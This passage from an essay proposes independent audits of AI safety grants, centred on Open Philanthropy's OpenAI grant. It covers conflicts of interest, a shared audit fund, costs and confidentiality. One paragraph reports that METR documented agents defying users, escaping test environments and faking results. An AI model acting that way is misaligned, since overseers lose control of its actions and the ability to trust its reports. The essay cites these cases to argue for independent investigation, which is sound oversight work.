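Anthropic's wealthy employees would be awkward sponsors for a review of the OpenAI grant because they could be biased in either direction. A finding that the grant sped up OpenAI would embarrass a competitor, but it would also embarrass Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, who leads the company and was advising Open Philanthropy when it made the grant.

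Coefficient has tried to limit its conflicts of interest. Tuna told Forbes India that she and Moskovitz had moved their stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated 500 million dollars in November 2025, into a non-profit vehicle. In October 2026 Coefficient promised to give the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets, any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies, according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

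Giving away the shares is a partial safeguard. Coefficient already gives the foundation large sums and could give less if the shares became valuable, so it might still gain indirectly. It also still has an interest in defending its past grants.

Several funders could pay into a common audit fund, ideally with some money from donors who own no AI shares, and appoint reviewers for fixed, non-renewable terms. The reviewers could include historians of technology, economists who study innovation and evaluators of foreign aid, who know less about AI but do not depend on AI funders. A technical adviser who disclosed every grant they had received could provide the missing expertise.

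The fund should hold several years' budget in cash, because a crash in the value of the leading AI companies would shrink many donors' fortunes at once, while the grants they had already made would still need reviewing. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely these companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person who replied would have guessed more than 10 per cent.

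### Proposals for outside review

Critics have called online for outsiders to re-examine Open Philanthropy's major decisions, but nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for auditing AI safety grants. The closest model is METR's proposal for investigating AI incidents. METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review the work, and could run the models and analyse their training data.

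A grant funder could copy this procedure almost step by step. It would log every suspected harm, including those it doubted, and give the worst cases to an outside investigator. The investigator would need the funder's emails, the grantee's budgets and permission to interview staff at both, instead of models and training data. The funder should agree to these terms before it knows which grant will come under suspicion.

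### Objections

An audit would take time from people who are already busy. In late 2025 three people at Coefficient were assessing more than 140 million dollars a year in grants for technical AI safety research. If they made 70 grants a year and spent two days on each harm record, they would use 140 working days, well over half of one person's year. Spending three days on each of the ten riskiest grants and half a day on each of the rest would cut the total to 60 days. Outside reviews cost more, but even a 300,000 dollar review of the OpenAI grant would have cost only 1 per cent of the grant's value.

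Audits could also make funders timid. Karnofsky told Patel, "Our goal is not to avoid harm at all costs", and a funder practising hits-based giving has to accept many failures. Penalising staff for every bad outcome would push them towards uncontroversial grants that achieve little. Reviewers should therefore judge whether staff looked honestly for harm and responded to warning signs, and treat a risky grant with a candid record as good work even if it failed. They should also examine a few rejected applications, because when staff refuse a useful project, nobody complains about the lost benefits.

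Some records are too sensitive to publish. Board members owe the company confidentiality, and a detailed account of how a research project could speed up AI might help someone do it. The funder could lodge a dated, sealed copy with a lawyer and publish a summary, then release the rest when the danger has passed. Reviewers can also tell readers whether the missing material matters. In the opening statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the Hugging Face investigators wrote that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

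False precision is the hardest problem. Commentators have argued over whether the OpenAI grant sped up the AI race by a thousandth of one per cent or by much more, and no record could have settled the question. Staff should put numbers only on claims that someone can later check, such as a 70 per cent chance that OpenAI would find another donor within a year. For the effect on the race as a whole, they could state the likely direction, give a wide range and name the assumption that matters most. Reviewers would still be unable to tell whether some grants did harm, and the published results should list those grants as undetermined.
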